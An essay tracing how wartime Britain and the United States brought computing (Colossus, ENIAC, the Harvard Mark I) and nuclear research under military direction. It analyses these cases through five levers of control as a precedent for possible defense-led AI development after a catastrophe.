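# Wartime militarization of computing and nuclear physics as a precedent for military-led AI

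## What does it mean to put a technology under military direction?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States turned two young fields of research, electronic computing and nuclear physics, into secret war work. British codebreakers used Colossus, an electronic machine, to attack German ciphers. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC, an electronic calculator, for the US Army. The Army also ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Less than seven years earlier, the German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission and published the result openly.

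Private companies have done most of the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The wartime history of computing and nuclear physics raises the question of whether defense establishments would end up leading AI development if a catastrophe struck while those companies were still building advanced AI. A defense establishment is a country's armed forces, its defense ministry and the intelligence bodies that serve them. A catastrophe here means a nuclear war or pandemic severe enough to disrupt the government and economy of at least one leading AI country.

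The conditional form leaves aside how likely such a disaster is. It also sets a fairly demanding test, because armed forces already buy AI and run it on classified networks. Their involvement alone after a catastrophe would therefore prove little; the balance of decision-making would have to shift toward them. Some analysts think a crisis could cause that shift. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, lists a catastrophic biological incident and a major military crisis among the conditions that might lead a government to seize AI companies outright. It also lists triggers that come from AI itself, such as a sudden jump in capability.

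### Five levers of control

A defense body can control five aspects of a research field: money, priorities, people, publication, and custody of the product. It seldom controls all five or none, and the early history of computing and fission has an example of each kind of control.

Funding is the most visible form of military influence over a technology, but on its own it is a poor guide to who is in charge. The American military indirectly funded Eckert and Mauchly's computer projects. Yet *Military Roots*, a chapter of the history *Creating the Computer*, describes those projects as relatively open compared with the codebreakers' secret machines. Nor did the funding stop the two men from going on to found the first private computer systems company.

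Priorities are decisions about what a program works on and whose orders come first when materials, labor or machines run short. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the American government's major commitment to the bomb from September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an Army officer, took charge and the project received a high priority rating, AA-1. A supplier that receives a rated order keeps its owners, managers and staff, and loses only the freedom to choose which customer to serve first. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives American presidents a similar power today.

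The third lever, people, covers who may, may not, or in the extreme case must work on a program. In the 1930s, US naval intelligence officers took their plans for mechanized codebreaking to Vannevar Bush, then dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bush thought their punched-card equipment far too slow and wanted special machinery that was orders of magnitude faster. A small secret group at MIT built such a machine, and according to *Military Roots*, both the machine and its builders then entered the Navy, though Bush, a civilian, had largely decided what to build. Control over people matters more than its cost suggests. Ord puts all the scientific work of the Manhattan Project at about 8 percent of the budget, but very few people could do that work, and no wartime government could have trained many more in time.

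A military can control what is published about an idea without running a research program on it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. He transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret, although no government was yet trying to develop the idea. Control of publication can also outlast other forms of military control. The US Navy paid for research on automatic control mechanisms at MIT before the war, and the government kept one student thesis from that laboratory classified until 1972.

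Custody means physically possessing the finished technology and having a say over who uses it. The US Army had custody of a differential analyzer, a mechanical and electrical machine for solving certain equations, which it installed at its proving ground in Maryland and used to calculate artillery firing tables. The War Department had paid for much of the research behind such machines, but Bush and his group at MIT directed most of that research, and the university kept the laboratory.

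### Funding, direction and ownership

These levers help distinguish three arrangements that public debate tends to confuse. Military funding uses only the money lever. Military direction is a defense body's power to decide what a research program works on, who works on it and what may be published. State ownership means the government holds legal title to the organization or its assets. A university laboratory with a Navy grant has military funding. If naval officers choose its projects, vet its staff and clear its papers for publication, it is under military direction, regardless of who owns it.

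Military direction of a technology requires more than funding but does not require ownership, and state ownership does not guarantee military direction. Britain's wartime codebreaking organization, the Government Code and Cypher School, belonged to the Foreign Office, a diplomatic ministry, even though much of what it produced went to the armed forces. More recently, the US government took a stake in the chip manufacturer Intel. Owning shares gives a government a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but does not give its military control over chip design.

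A dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, and the AI company Anthropic shows the difference between using a technology and directing it. Anthropic had already placed its Claude models in classified government systems, but it refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department reportedly objected. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as one over who sets the limits of acceptable use. In terms of the five levers, the department paid for the product and had access to it, but wanted authority that a customer does not normally have.

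Governments may acquire such authority piecemeal. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a process in which the US government gradually tightens its control over AI companies without taking them over. The essay lists thirteen groups of policy tools, including oversight of daily operations, restrictions on staff, classification of research and the purchase of shares. One of its writers adds in the comments that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

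A reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that if officials became alarmed enough, they would find ways around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something almost indistinguishable from it. This is a serious point about catastrophes, since emergencies do weaken ordinary obstacles. But it also suggests that if a private company under close state control would behave like a nationalized one, who sets its priorities, picks its people and clears its papers for publication is more useful evidence than who legally owns it.

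### What there is to control in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one model can handle many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power because the boundary moves as the technology improves. A defense ministry that has today's best model will therefore not control the frontier for long unless it can also direct the work on that model's successors.

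Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training on data, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish theirs for download, while others keep them on their own or rented machines and let customers use the model over the internet. Custody of a model therefore differs from custody of a bomb in a bunker, because an army that holds a copy of the weights can't be sure it has the only one.

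Computing power, or "compute", consists of the chips, software and data centers that developers need to train and run models. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some developers own this hardware and others rent it. An official who uses the priorities lever to allocate chips and electricity in an emergency therefore also largely decides which models get trained. This dependence on compute is weakening somewhat for smaller models, which developers can now train cheaply on the outputs of larger ones. Developers can also spread the work over several sites.

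### Reasoning from one war

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed over the others. In 2024 a US congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification is that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do enormous harm.

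The Second World War is useful for studying military direction because it is a well-documented case of an emergency that began while a technology was still being developed, and historians can trace who took charge and why. Ord adds that the people involved understood early how much the bomb would matter, so their choices show how governments behave when they know the stakes.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the attempts of the 1940s to place atomic energy under international control. They warn that the whole episode may amount to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to focus less on the outcome than on how officials formed beliefs, responded to information and chose a strategy. Likewise, the fact that the US Army ended up running the bomb project is less useful than the reasons that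 persuaded officials to give the Army the project, because one can ask whether each reason would also apply to AI. The record is also slanted, since far more has been written about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

All five major powers that Ord compares attempted to build the bomb during the war, so it offers slightly more than one observation. He calls this something of a natural experiment, and not all of its results support the idea that war pushes research into military hands and speeds it up. Germany set up a secret nuclear project in its war office in the spring of 1939, before the fighting began, and never built a bomb. Britain led on theory, but, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, it had more pressing uses for its resources and eventually paused its program and sent its experts to join the American one. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear program from 1939 but moved it far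 down its list of priorities when Germany invaded in 1941. By 1943 the revived program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

The Soviet case deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of AI. The United States built the bomb with its factories intact, and by Ord's calculation the project cost as much as nine days of its war spending. A catastrophe as defined above would disrupt the economy of a leading AI country. For a country hit directly, the closer parallel may be the Soviet Union in 1941, where the emergency deprived the research of resources. The five programs are not independent tests, however, because all the powers had access to much the same published physics, Britain and the United States merged their efforts, and Soviet spies supplied ideas that Soviet physicists had missed.

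Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about strategy, offers examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This argument is persuasive for policy lessons but less helpful for predictions, which hold only if the causes at work in the 1940s would be at work again. The comparison may also influence events whether or not it is sound. The Cairo Review warns that when Americans describe AI as a nuclear-scale technology, Chinese officials may take it as a signal of US intentions, and that both governments could then pull their AI companies closer to the state.

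Ord advises reading the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land," rather than as a map. The first difference he lists between that period and the present is that the world is not now on the brink of total war. A nuclear war would remove that difference, and a severe pandemic would put governments under comparable strain without giving them an enemy to race. His other differences, that AI is not itself a weapon and that the organizations building it are largely companies, would remain in either case.

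## How did computing become war work in Britain and the United States?

In 1939 companies and universities did much of the work on calculating machines, as companies do with AI today. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, George Stibitz built calculators from ordinary telephone relays. National Cash Register (NCR), which sold business machines, had a prototype electronic calculator by 1940, according to *Military Roots*. Britain's Post Office, which also ran the telephone system, was using thousands of vacuum tubes in experimental equipment that connected telephone exchanges. A tube can switch a current far faster than a relay, which has moving parts, so electronics appealed to anyone with an enormous amount of counting to do. By 1942 that included British codebreakers and American artillery experts.

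### The Lorenz cipher

German army commands beyond the reach of the central European cable network sent their highest-level messages by radio teleprinter. They enciphered them with a machine made by the Lorenz company, which was attached to the teleprinter. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals, or bits. The Lorenz machine had twelve wheels that generated a second stream of bits, called the key, and added the key to the message one bit at a time. Equal bits gave 0, and different bits gave 1. Adding the same key again restores the original message, so a receiving machine with its wheels in the same positions printed plain German automatically.

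To read a message, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed the pattern of pins around each wheel and each wheel's starting position. The Germans at first kept the same patterns for weeks, but they changed the starting positions with every message. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, worked out the structure of the machine in January 1942 without having seen one. In November he devised a way to find the starting positions by counting. The arithmetic was simple, but there was far too much of it to do by hand.

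*Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (Copeland, 2004) explains how Tutte's method exploited a flaw in the machine's design. Five of the wheels moved forward at every character. Another five either all moved or all stood still, and while they stood still their contribution to the key did not change. Tutte therefore looked at changes, writing 0 where a bit matched the one before it and 1 where it differed. The pauses and the German operators' habit of repeating certain characters both produced extra zeros.

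The test combined the first two of the message's five bit streams and compared their changes with those of the first two regularly moving wheels. The two sequences agreed slightly more than half the time if the codebreakers had lined up the wheels correctly, and about half the time, as expected by chance, if they had not.

### What Colossus counted

Those two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible pairs of starting positions. Suppose an intercepted message has 5,000 characters. A wrong pair should produce about 2,500 matches, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 35. If the correct pair agrees 55 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), it should produce about 2,750 matches, which is about seven standard deviations above chance. The highest-scoring of the 1,270 wrong pairs will usually produce only about 2,615, so the correct pair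 is easy to identify.

The method is less reliable on short messages. With 1,000 characters, the same bias would give 550 matches instead of the 500 expected by chance. That is only about three standard deviations higher, and a wrong pair could easily match as often by luck. Copeland gives about 1,000 characters as the minimum for the method.

Colossus read the message from a loop of paper tape at up to 5,000 characters a second, so each pass through this example would take one second. At one pair of positions per pass, trying all 1,271 pairs would take about 21 minutes, close to the ten or twenty minutes that Priestley and Haigh give for a run of this type in *Colossus* (2019). Later versions tested five positions of one wheel at once and needed only 279 passes, which would take less than five minutes. A clerk making one comparison every second without a break would need more than ten weeks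 to find the starting positions of only two of the twelve wheels.

Operators set a threshold, and Colossus printed only the scores that passed it, with the wheel positions that produced them. Further runs found the positions of the other three regularly moving wheels. Codebreakers in another section usually found the rest by hand.

### Who was in charge of Colossus?

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley Park in August 1942, thought machines could do Tutte's counting. In December he got permission to set up a section for this. Its first machine arrived in June 1943 and became known as Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. It read the message from one loop of tape and the wheel patterns from another, at up to 2,000 characters a second. The loops had to stay exactly in step, and the strain often tore them.

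Tommy Flowers led a group of about fifty people at the Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill in London, which had helped to automate telephone exchanges before the war. He proposed replacing the second tape with electronic circuits that imitated the Lorenz wheels. Newman seems to have doubted that a machine with so many tubes could be reliable. But Flowers had already used 3,000 to 4,000 tubes in telephone equipment, and the first Colossus needed only about 1,500. Tubes also failed much less often if they were left on. Flowers told Copeland that Alan Turing had contributed nothing to the design of Colossus, though popular accounts often credit Turing with the machine.

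Colossus passed its first trials on 8 December 1943. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), an edition of the codebreakers' 1945 report, dates its delivery to 18 January 1944 and its first operational use to February. By the end of the war ten machines were in service and engineers were assembling an eleventh. Newman's section grew from 18 people in April 1943 to 325 two years later, including 273 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, who operated the machines and did routine calculations.

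Historians disagree about how much official support Flowers had. Times Higher Education's *The titans who won key battle* repeats the familiar account that his team worked for almost a year without an official requisition while Bletchley remained sceptical. In some tellings, he also paid for components himself. In *Contextualizing Colossus*, Haigh and Priestley (2020) reject this story. They point to a February 1943 note to the Post Office's chief engineer from Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military adviser. Writing on behalf of the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, Ismay authorized "every facility" for the work on codebreaking machines.

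Records from 1943 also show close contact between the Post Office and Bletchley Park. BT's *Research Branch Secret War Diary*, kept by the Post Office engineers, records that Flowers visited Commander Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, on 5 February to discuss delays to other codebreaking equipment. In May a senior official assured the Post Office that the prime minister had authorized one of his staff to ask government departments for whatever priorities the codebreakers needed.

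These documents show that Flowers had the idea for Colossus while working within a program backed by the very top of government. Without that backing, he could hardly have obtained thousands of scarce components in the middle of a war. None of these documents proves that anyone ordered the machine before he began work on it, and according to the codebreakers' 1945 report, it was entirely his idea.

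A secret branch of the state, rather than the Army, directed the Colossus program. The armed forces were sponsors and customers of the program and supplied much of its labor, but Bletchley Park answered to the Foreign Office, and the Post Office was a civilian department. Army officers and civilian academics worked side by side. The intelligence staff who translated the decrypted messages suggested which radio links to attack, but they could not give the codebreakers orders.

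Haigh and Priestley argue that the success of Colossus depended on capabilities that the British state had developed before the war. The government already employed the codebreakers and the country's best telephone engineers, so its departments could work together to build the machine without taking over a company or creating a new agency. The American government had no telephone engineers of its own and had to look for expertise in universities and private firms.

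### ENIAC and the firing tables

A gun crew uses a firing table to find how high to aim to hit a target at a given distance, with corrections for wind, air temperature and the type of shell. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland produced these tables, but by 1942 it was falling behind. Every new combination of gun and shell required another table, and each table drew on thousands of trajectories. The staff computed each trajectory in small steps, recalculating the shell's speed and direction at every step.

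The Army first turned to NCR. Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma, who ran the company's electronics laboratory, had shown Army officers working calculator circuits. But the US Navy also wanted the laboratory, because the German navy had changed its Enigma cipher early in 1942, which stopped the Allies from reading U-boat messages, and shipping losses in the Atlantic were rising sharply. Late that year the Navy took over the laboratory despite the Army's protests. *Military Roots* reports that the laboratory's staff grew from 20 to 1,100 at its peak, and that the NCR plant built about 1,200 codebreaking machines during the war.

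The takeover may have led indirectly to ENIAC, because the Army then had to look elsewhere for a fast calculator. It settled on a proposal it had ignored, from Eckert and Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania. A defense establishment does not always act as a single body. Here two of its branches competed for a handful of engineers, and civilian research lost out to both. By the end of 1942, NCR and MIT had each abandoned their civilian work on electronic calculators.

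In June 1943 the Army's Ordnance Department signed a contract with the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. Martin Weik, who worked at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory after the war, gives the terms in *The ENIAC Story* (1961). The first agreement provided $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804, required the university to deliver a working machine as well, and put the laboratory in charge of technical supervision.

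The ENIAC project followed the contract model, in which the state pays universities and firms to do war research while they keep their own staff and management. Most American war research was done this way, usually through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian-run agency, but for ENIAC the Army dealt directly with the University of Pennsylvania. The Army specified the problem and kept the project secret. Eckert and Mauchly remained civilians and made the main design decisions, including the use of about 18,000 vacuum tubes, roughly twelve times as many as the first Colossus had.

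Weik also compares how long each method took to compute the path of a shell in flight for 60 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours. The differential analyzer, the mechanical equation-solver the Army already used, took 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time.

One person would need 60,000 hours, or about thirty working years, to compute the 3,000 trajectories that a table might require. A differential analyzer running day and night would take a month, and ENIAC would take 25 hours. Setting ENIAC's switches and cables for a new type of problem could also take days, but the staff could then run thousands of similar cases.

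ENIAC was finished too late to help the soldiers for whom the Army had ordered it. Japan surrendered in the late summer of 1945, and the machine began its first large job that December, for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised both Los Alamos and the ballistics laboratory, had suggested using it for this work. Two Los Alamos physicists, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, used ENIAC to study whether a proposed hydrogen bomb would ignite. The Army presented the machine to the press in February 1946 and later moved it to Maryland. The Computer History Museum's *Military/Aerospace* lists ballistics tables and hydrogen bomb designs among ENIAC's uses.

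ENIAC could switch from artillery to nuclear weapons work because it could perform many kinds of calculation. Sources disagree on whether Colossus could have done the same. *Military Roots* claims that, in theory, operators could have programmed it for conventional mathematics. Priestley and Haigh began with a similar view and set out to write the general manual that Colossus never had. After reconstructing its controls, they concluded that users could not program it and that other work would have required substantial hardware changes. Their conclusion is more convincing because it rests on a detailed study of what each switch and circuit did. A machine that did only one job was no disadvantage to the Foreign Office, but the Army had paid for a tool with many possible users, and weapons designers became the first.

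### Harvard and Berlin

Howard Aiken of Harvard University designed the Harvard Mark I, a large electromechanical calculator, and IBM began building it with its own money before the United States entered the war. The Navy then took it over. Aiken, a naval reserve officer, returned to Harvard to run the machine much like a naval unit, with a crew of Navy personnel. But Harvard and IBM unveiled it publicly in August 1944, while Colossus and ENIAC were still secret.

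In Germany, the young engineer Konrad Zuse had built his first computer in his parents' Berlin apartment with money from family and friends. By May 1941 he had completed the Z3, which used telephone relays and carried out instructions punched into film. It was more flexible than Colossus and ran more than two years earlier. A German aviation research institute partly funded the Z3, but no part of the armed forces adopted it or tried to build more.

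The German army drafted Zuse in 1939, but he obtained his release to do calculations for the aircraft manufacturer Henschel. His friend Helmut Schreyer proposed a much faster computer with about 2,000 tubes. Zuse later said that officials lost interest when they heard it would take about two years to build, because they expected to win the war sooner. Allied bombing destroyed Zuse's Z3 computer.

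### Scoring the four cases

The table scores how far a defense establishment controlled each machine during the war and just after it. For Colossus, the defense establishment includes Bletchley Park. Most of the Colossus scores would be lower if only the armed forces counted.

| Lever | Colossus | ENIAC | Harvard Mark I | Zuse's Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Full: the state paid | Full: the Army paid | Partial: IBM paid first, then the Navy | Slight: mostly private money |
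| Priorities | Full: codebreaking only | Partial: the Army set the task, engineers chose the design | Full once the Navy took over | None: Zuse chose his own projects |
| People | Partial: the Post Office kept its engineers | Slight: the university kept its staff | Full: a naval officer and crew ran it | Partial: the army drafted Zuse, then released him |
| Publication | Full, and for three decades | Full until February 1946 | Slight: a public unveiling in 1944 | Slight: obscure more than secret |
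| Custody | Full: Bletchley Park held the machines | Full after delivery to the Army | Partial: the Navy ran it at Harvard | None: Zuse kept it in his workshop |

What an enemy could do with information about a computer explains its secrecy better than whether the military staffed the project. Newspapers reported on the Mark I even though a naval officer ran it. The Army kept ENIAC secret until after the war even though civilians built it, but Moore School staff were circulating the design of its successor by the summer of 1945. If the Germans had learned about Colossus, they could have changed their cipher and made the machine useless, whereas a fast calculator remained just as useful after people had heard of it.

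The cases also suggest that war does not automatically lead a military to adopt a technology. Bletchley Park, the ballistics laboratory and the Navy's codebreakers each had an urgent backlog of work, knew of engineers who might be able to clear it, and were willing to wait a year or more for a machine to be built. German officials had one of the world's best computer designers in Berlin, but they expected the war to end before his work could be of use.

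## How did the atomic bomb project pass from scientists to the Army?

In March 1939, about two months after news of fission reached the United States, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. The Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed, but did nothing more. American-born physicists were not used to thinking of physics as a source of weapons, according to the official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). Refugees from Europe, centered on Leo Szilard, therefore did most of the early lobbying. By 1943 the Army was running the whole project, but it had gained control of the five levers at different times, and of some only in part.

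### Committees and contracts, 1939 to 1941

With Szilard's help, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that the economist Alexander Sachs presented the case in October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee. Its chairman was a civilian, Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, and its other two members were an Army colonel and a Navy commander. At first the armed forces influenced the work only by funding it, and only slightly. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials, and by November scientists had spent about $3,200 of it.

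Scientists themselves began the effort to restrict publication on fission. In the spring of 1939 Szilard's group asked leading physicists to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, and papers kept appearing for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to vet papers for American journals. Editors sent papers they had doubts about to Breit, who usually consulted colleagues before telling the editor whether to print them. Smyth judged this voluntary arrangement very successful.

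In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, head of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Bush ran the new civilian agency, which absorbed the Uranium Committee and removed the officers from it. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and blocked further articles on uranium. Control over priorities and people had moved away from the armed forces, even though France was collapsing and the war was going badly for Britain.

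The sources differ slightly on funding. Gosling writes that the NDRC, unlike the old committee, did not depend on the military for funds. Smyth, a Princeton physicist who joined the uranium committee in 1941, writes that the Army and Navy still supplied the first funds for its contracts. Both can be true if the NDRC had its own budget but did not at first spend it on uranium, in which case the services were paying for research that civilians directed.

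Under the NDRC's contract model, the uranium committee recommended a project, the NDRC approved it, and a university or company signed a contract to carry it out. Columbia signed the first uranium contract in November 1940, receiving $40,000 for a year of experiments on whether uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. A year later the NDRC had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside the new OSRD, with Bush as director. Bush then reported directly to the president, which helped him in dealings with other departments.

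### The British report

Bush still had no convincing evidence that a bomb would be ready in time to be used in the war. In May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton told him that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and a second report in July offered no prospect of immediate applications.

British scientists were more confident. Their committee, code-named MAUD, had studied uranium-235, the isotope that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of the pure isotope would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

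Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, probably sped up a decision the Americans were already moving toward. He flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered the report, and discovered that Briggs had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ord gives Oliphant much of the credit for the American response. But Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had already received a draft through the NDRC's London office in July, and Smyth mentions Oliphant's visit as only one of many informal discussions.

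Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible on research and to explore construction with the Army, but not to start production without further approval. Roosevelt also limited discussion of policy to himself, the vice president, the secretary of war, Bush, Conant and the Army chief of staff, General George Marshall. These six now set the project's priorities, and Marshall was the only serving soldier among them.

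### Bush invites the Army in

On 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush himself proposed to the vice president and the secretary of war that the Army take over the project when full-scale construction began. He also suggested assigning a technically trained officer to learn about uranium in the meantime.

Cost estimates rose quickly. In December 1941 Bush expected to need four or five million dollars for engineering plans and pilot plants. By May 1942 Conant estimated $500 million for full production, because five ways of making bomb material looked about equally promising and dropping any of them might cause a serious delay. He also thought the Germans might be some distance ahead. That month the program's scientific leaders recommended preparing four of the methods for production.

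Roosevelt approved the expansion in June. The Army Corps of Engineers told Colonel James Marshall to form a new district for the project, later known as the Manhattan District. The Army became responsible for engineering design, procurement and site selection, and would have custody of the plants. Its share of the proposed 1943 budget was $54 million, or about 60 percent. The OSRD kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants, and civilians still directed the research.

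This division worked badly. Marshall put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the two organizations. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, wanted an overseas command and thought the project had little chance of success. Sciencemadness' *Groves takes command* quotes Bush's reaction after meeting him: "I fear we are in the soup!" Within two days Groves moved to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a higher priority rating for the project's materials.

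Later that month a Military Policy Committee took over the project's general policy. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. Groves was its executive officer. On 1 May 1943 the Army also took over the research contracts, which ended the OSRD's formal role.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* calls the period that followed one of "complete Army control." The Army did control money, contracts and daily orders, but Groves still answered to a committee with a civilian chairman, and the president continued to approve the broad program.

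### Why the Army?

The scientists' leaders needed someone who could build factories. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to other uranium, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight, which took enormous plants. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium was easier to purify, but it required large reactors and remote-controlled chemical works. The OSRD mainly arranged research, while the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to acquire land and run big construction sites.

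Materials were another problem, because money could not buy steel or machinery ahead of orders with a higher priority rating. Bush and Conant warned Roosevelt in a June 1942 report that the program could not proceed quickly without taking scientists and critical materials from other war work. The District's official history, Manhattan District (1947), attributes the project's pace largely to its priority ratings and describes repeated efforts to keep up as ratings inflated during the war. A high rating no longer guarantees quick delivery once many projects have one, and an Army officer was better placed than a professor to argue for a new rating.

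The third reason was secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the program's leaders believed the Army was best prepared to keep the work secret in wartime. The NDRC had already adopted the services' security rules, including clearances and compartmentalization (giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks). These arrangements were adequate for a few university laboratories but less suited to the industrial contracts of 1942 and the tens of thousands of employees who would follow.

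The order of the transfer suggests that construction was the main reason for it. The Army took over the research contracts last, almost a year after engineering and procurement. Most of the secret knowledge was in the research laboratories, so the Army would probably have taken over those contracts first if secrecy had been the main reason. Bush had also tied the handover to construction from the beginning. The reasons overlapped, however, because large building sites made secrets harder to keep and used up scarce materials.

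*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a CSIS paper by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, supports a larger Army role in AI. It argues that scientists made the Manhattan Project's breakthroughs while the Army built and guarded the places where they worked, and proposes that the Army could similarly help build and protect data centers. This account covers much of what the Manhattan District did but leaves out the Army's influence on technical choices. In November 1942, on the advice of Groves and Conant, the Military Policy Committee canceled the centrifuge method of separating uranium and decided to skip the pilot-plant stage for three other methods.

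### Money and labor

By Ord's count, the American program cost about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, more than a hundred times as much. Gosling gives a higher total of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

Ord gives two incompatible estimates of the program's peak share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year. He puts it at about 0.05 percent in his opening section, but at 0.4 percent, in 1944, in his section on costs. He also estimates in the costs section that the whole program cost 0.75 percent of one year's GDP.

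The later figures fit Ord's totals. If $1.83 billion was 0.75 percent of GDP, then GDP was about $244 billion. The project spent about 51 percent of its total, or $930 million, in 1944. That was 0.38 percent of GDP, or roughly one dollar in every 260, which is about eight times the one two-thousandth given in Ord's opening section. One two-thousandth of GDP would have been about $120 million, less than seven weeks of the project's spending in 1944.

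Employment on the atomic bomb project peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, or about one in every 520 American workers. This figure counts only contractors' employees. The project also had several thousand military personnel, so the great majority of people working on it were civilians, even though it was an Army project. Turnover was so high that about 500,000 people worked on it at some point.

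About two thirds of the money went into building facilities. The uranium plants and other works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 60 percent of the total, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for another 20 percent. Scientific work received 8 percent, about $146 million, split evenly between the Los Alamos laboratory and other research. This was nearly ten times what the whole program had cost before Groves arrived.

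### What stayed civilian

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that would design the bomb, to serve as Army officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, agreed at first. But he had to recruit physicists, many of whom already had war work at civilian laboratories.

At a New York hotel on 30 January 1943, Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, who were developing radar at MIT, pressed Oppenheimer about who would have final authority over the laboratory, according to Bob Seidel's article *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* on Sciencemadness. Bacher recalled that they were "horrified" to learn that scientists would take commissions. Oppenheimer told Conant their main objection was that the whole laboratory would have to obey military superiors' orders on any issue and would lose its scientific autonomy. He also warned that physicists who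 had already agreed to come might change their minds.

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out a compromise on 25 February. Los Alamos would begin as a strictly civilian laboratory under a contract between the War Department and the University of California, with terms much like an ordinary OSRD contract. Its scientists and engineers would become officers when large-scale and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than January 1944, but nobody who joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

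The letter also divided authority within the laboratory. Oppenheimer, as scientific director, was responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians. A separate commanding officer, who reported to Groves, was responsible for military personnel, living conditions and guards. The guards were to maintain the secrecy precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. Oppenheimer's freedom was limited because the Military Policy Committee set the goals and he had to reach them as early as possible.

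Bacher accepted a post but submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked as a consultant. Even with the compromise, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came to Los Alamos. The laboratory never became military, and Seidel reports that Groves did not raise the plan again. Groves could approve Oppenheimer's clearance against a counterintelligence officer's advice, but he could not make the physicists wear uniforms, so the Army's control over people was real but incomplete.

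Industry also kept its own managers. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant, and he appealed to patriotism and to the president's interest in the project. The company's managers were reluctant and warned that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. AIP's *Manhattan Project* dates DuPont's agreement to 3 October 1942, though Gosling describes the company as still resisting that autumn.

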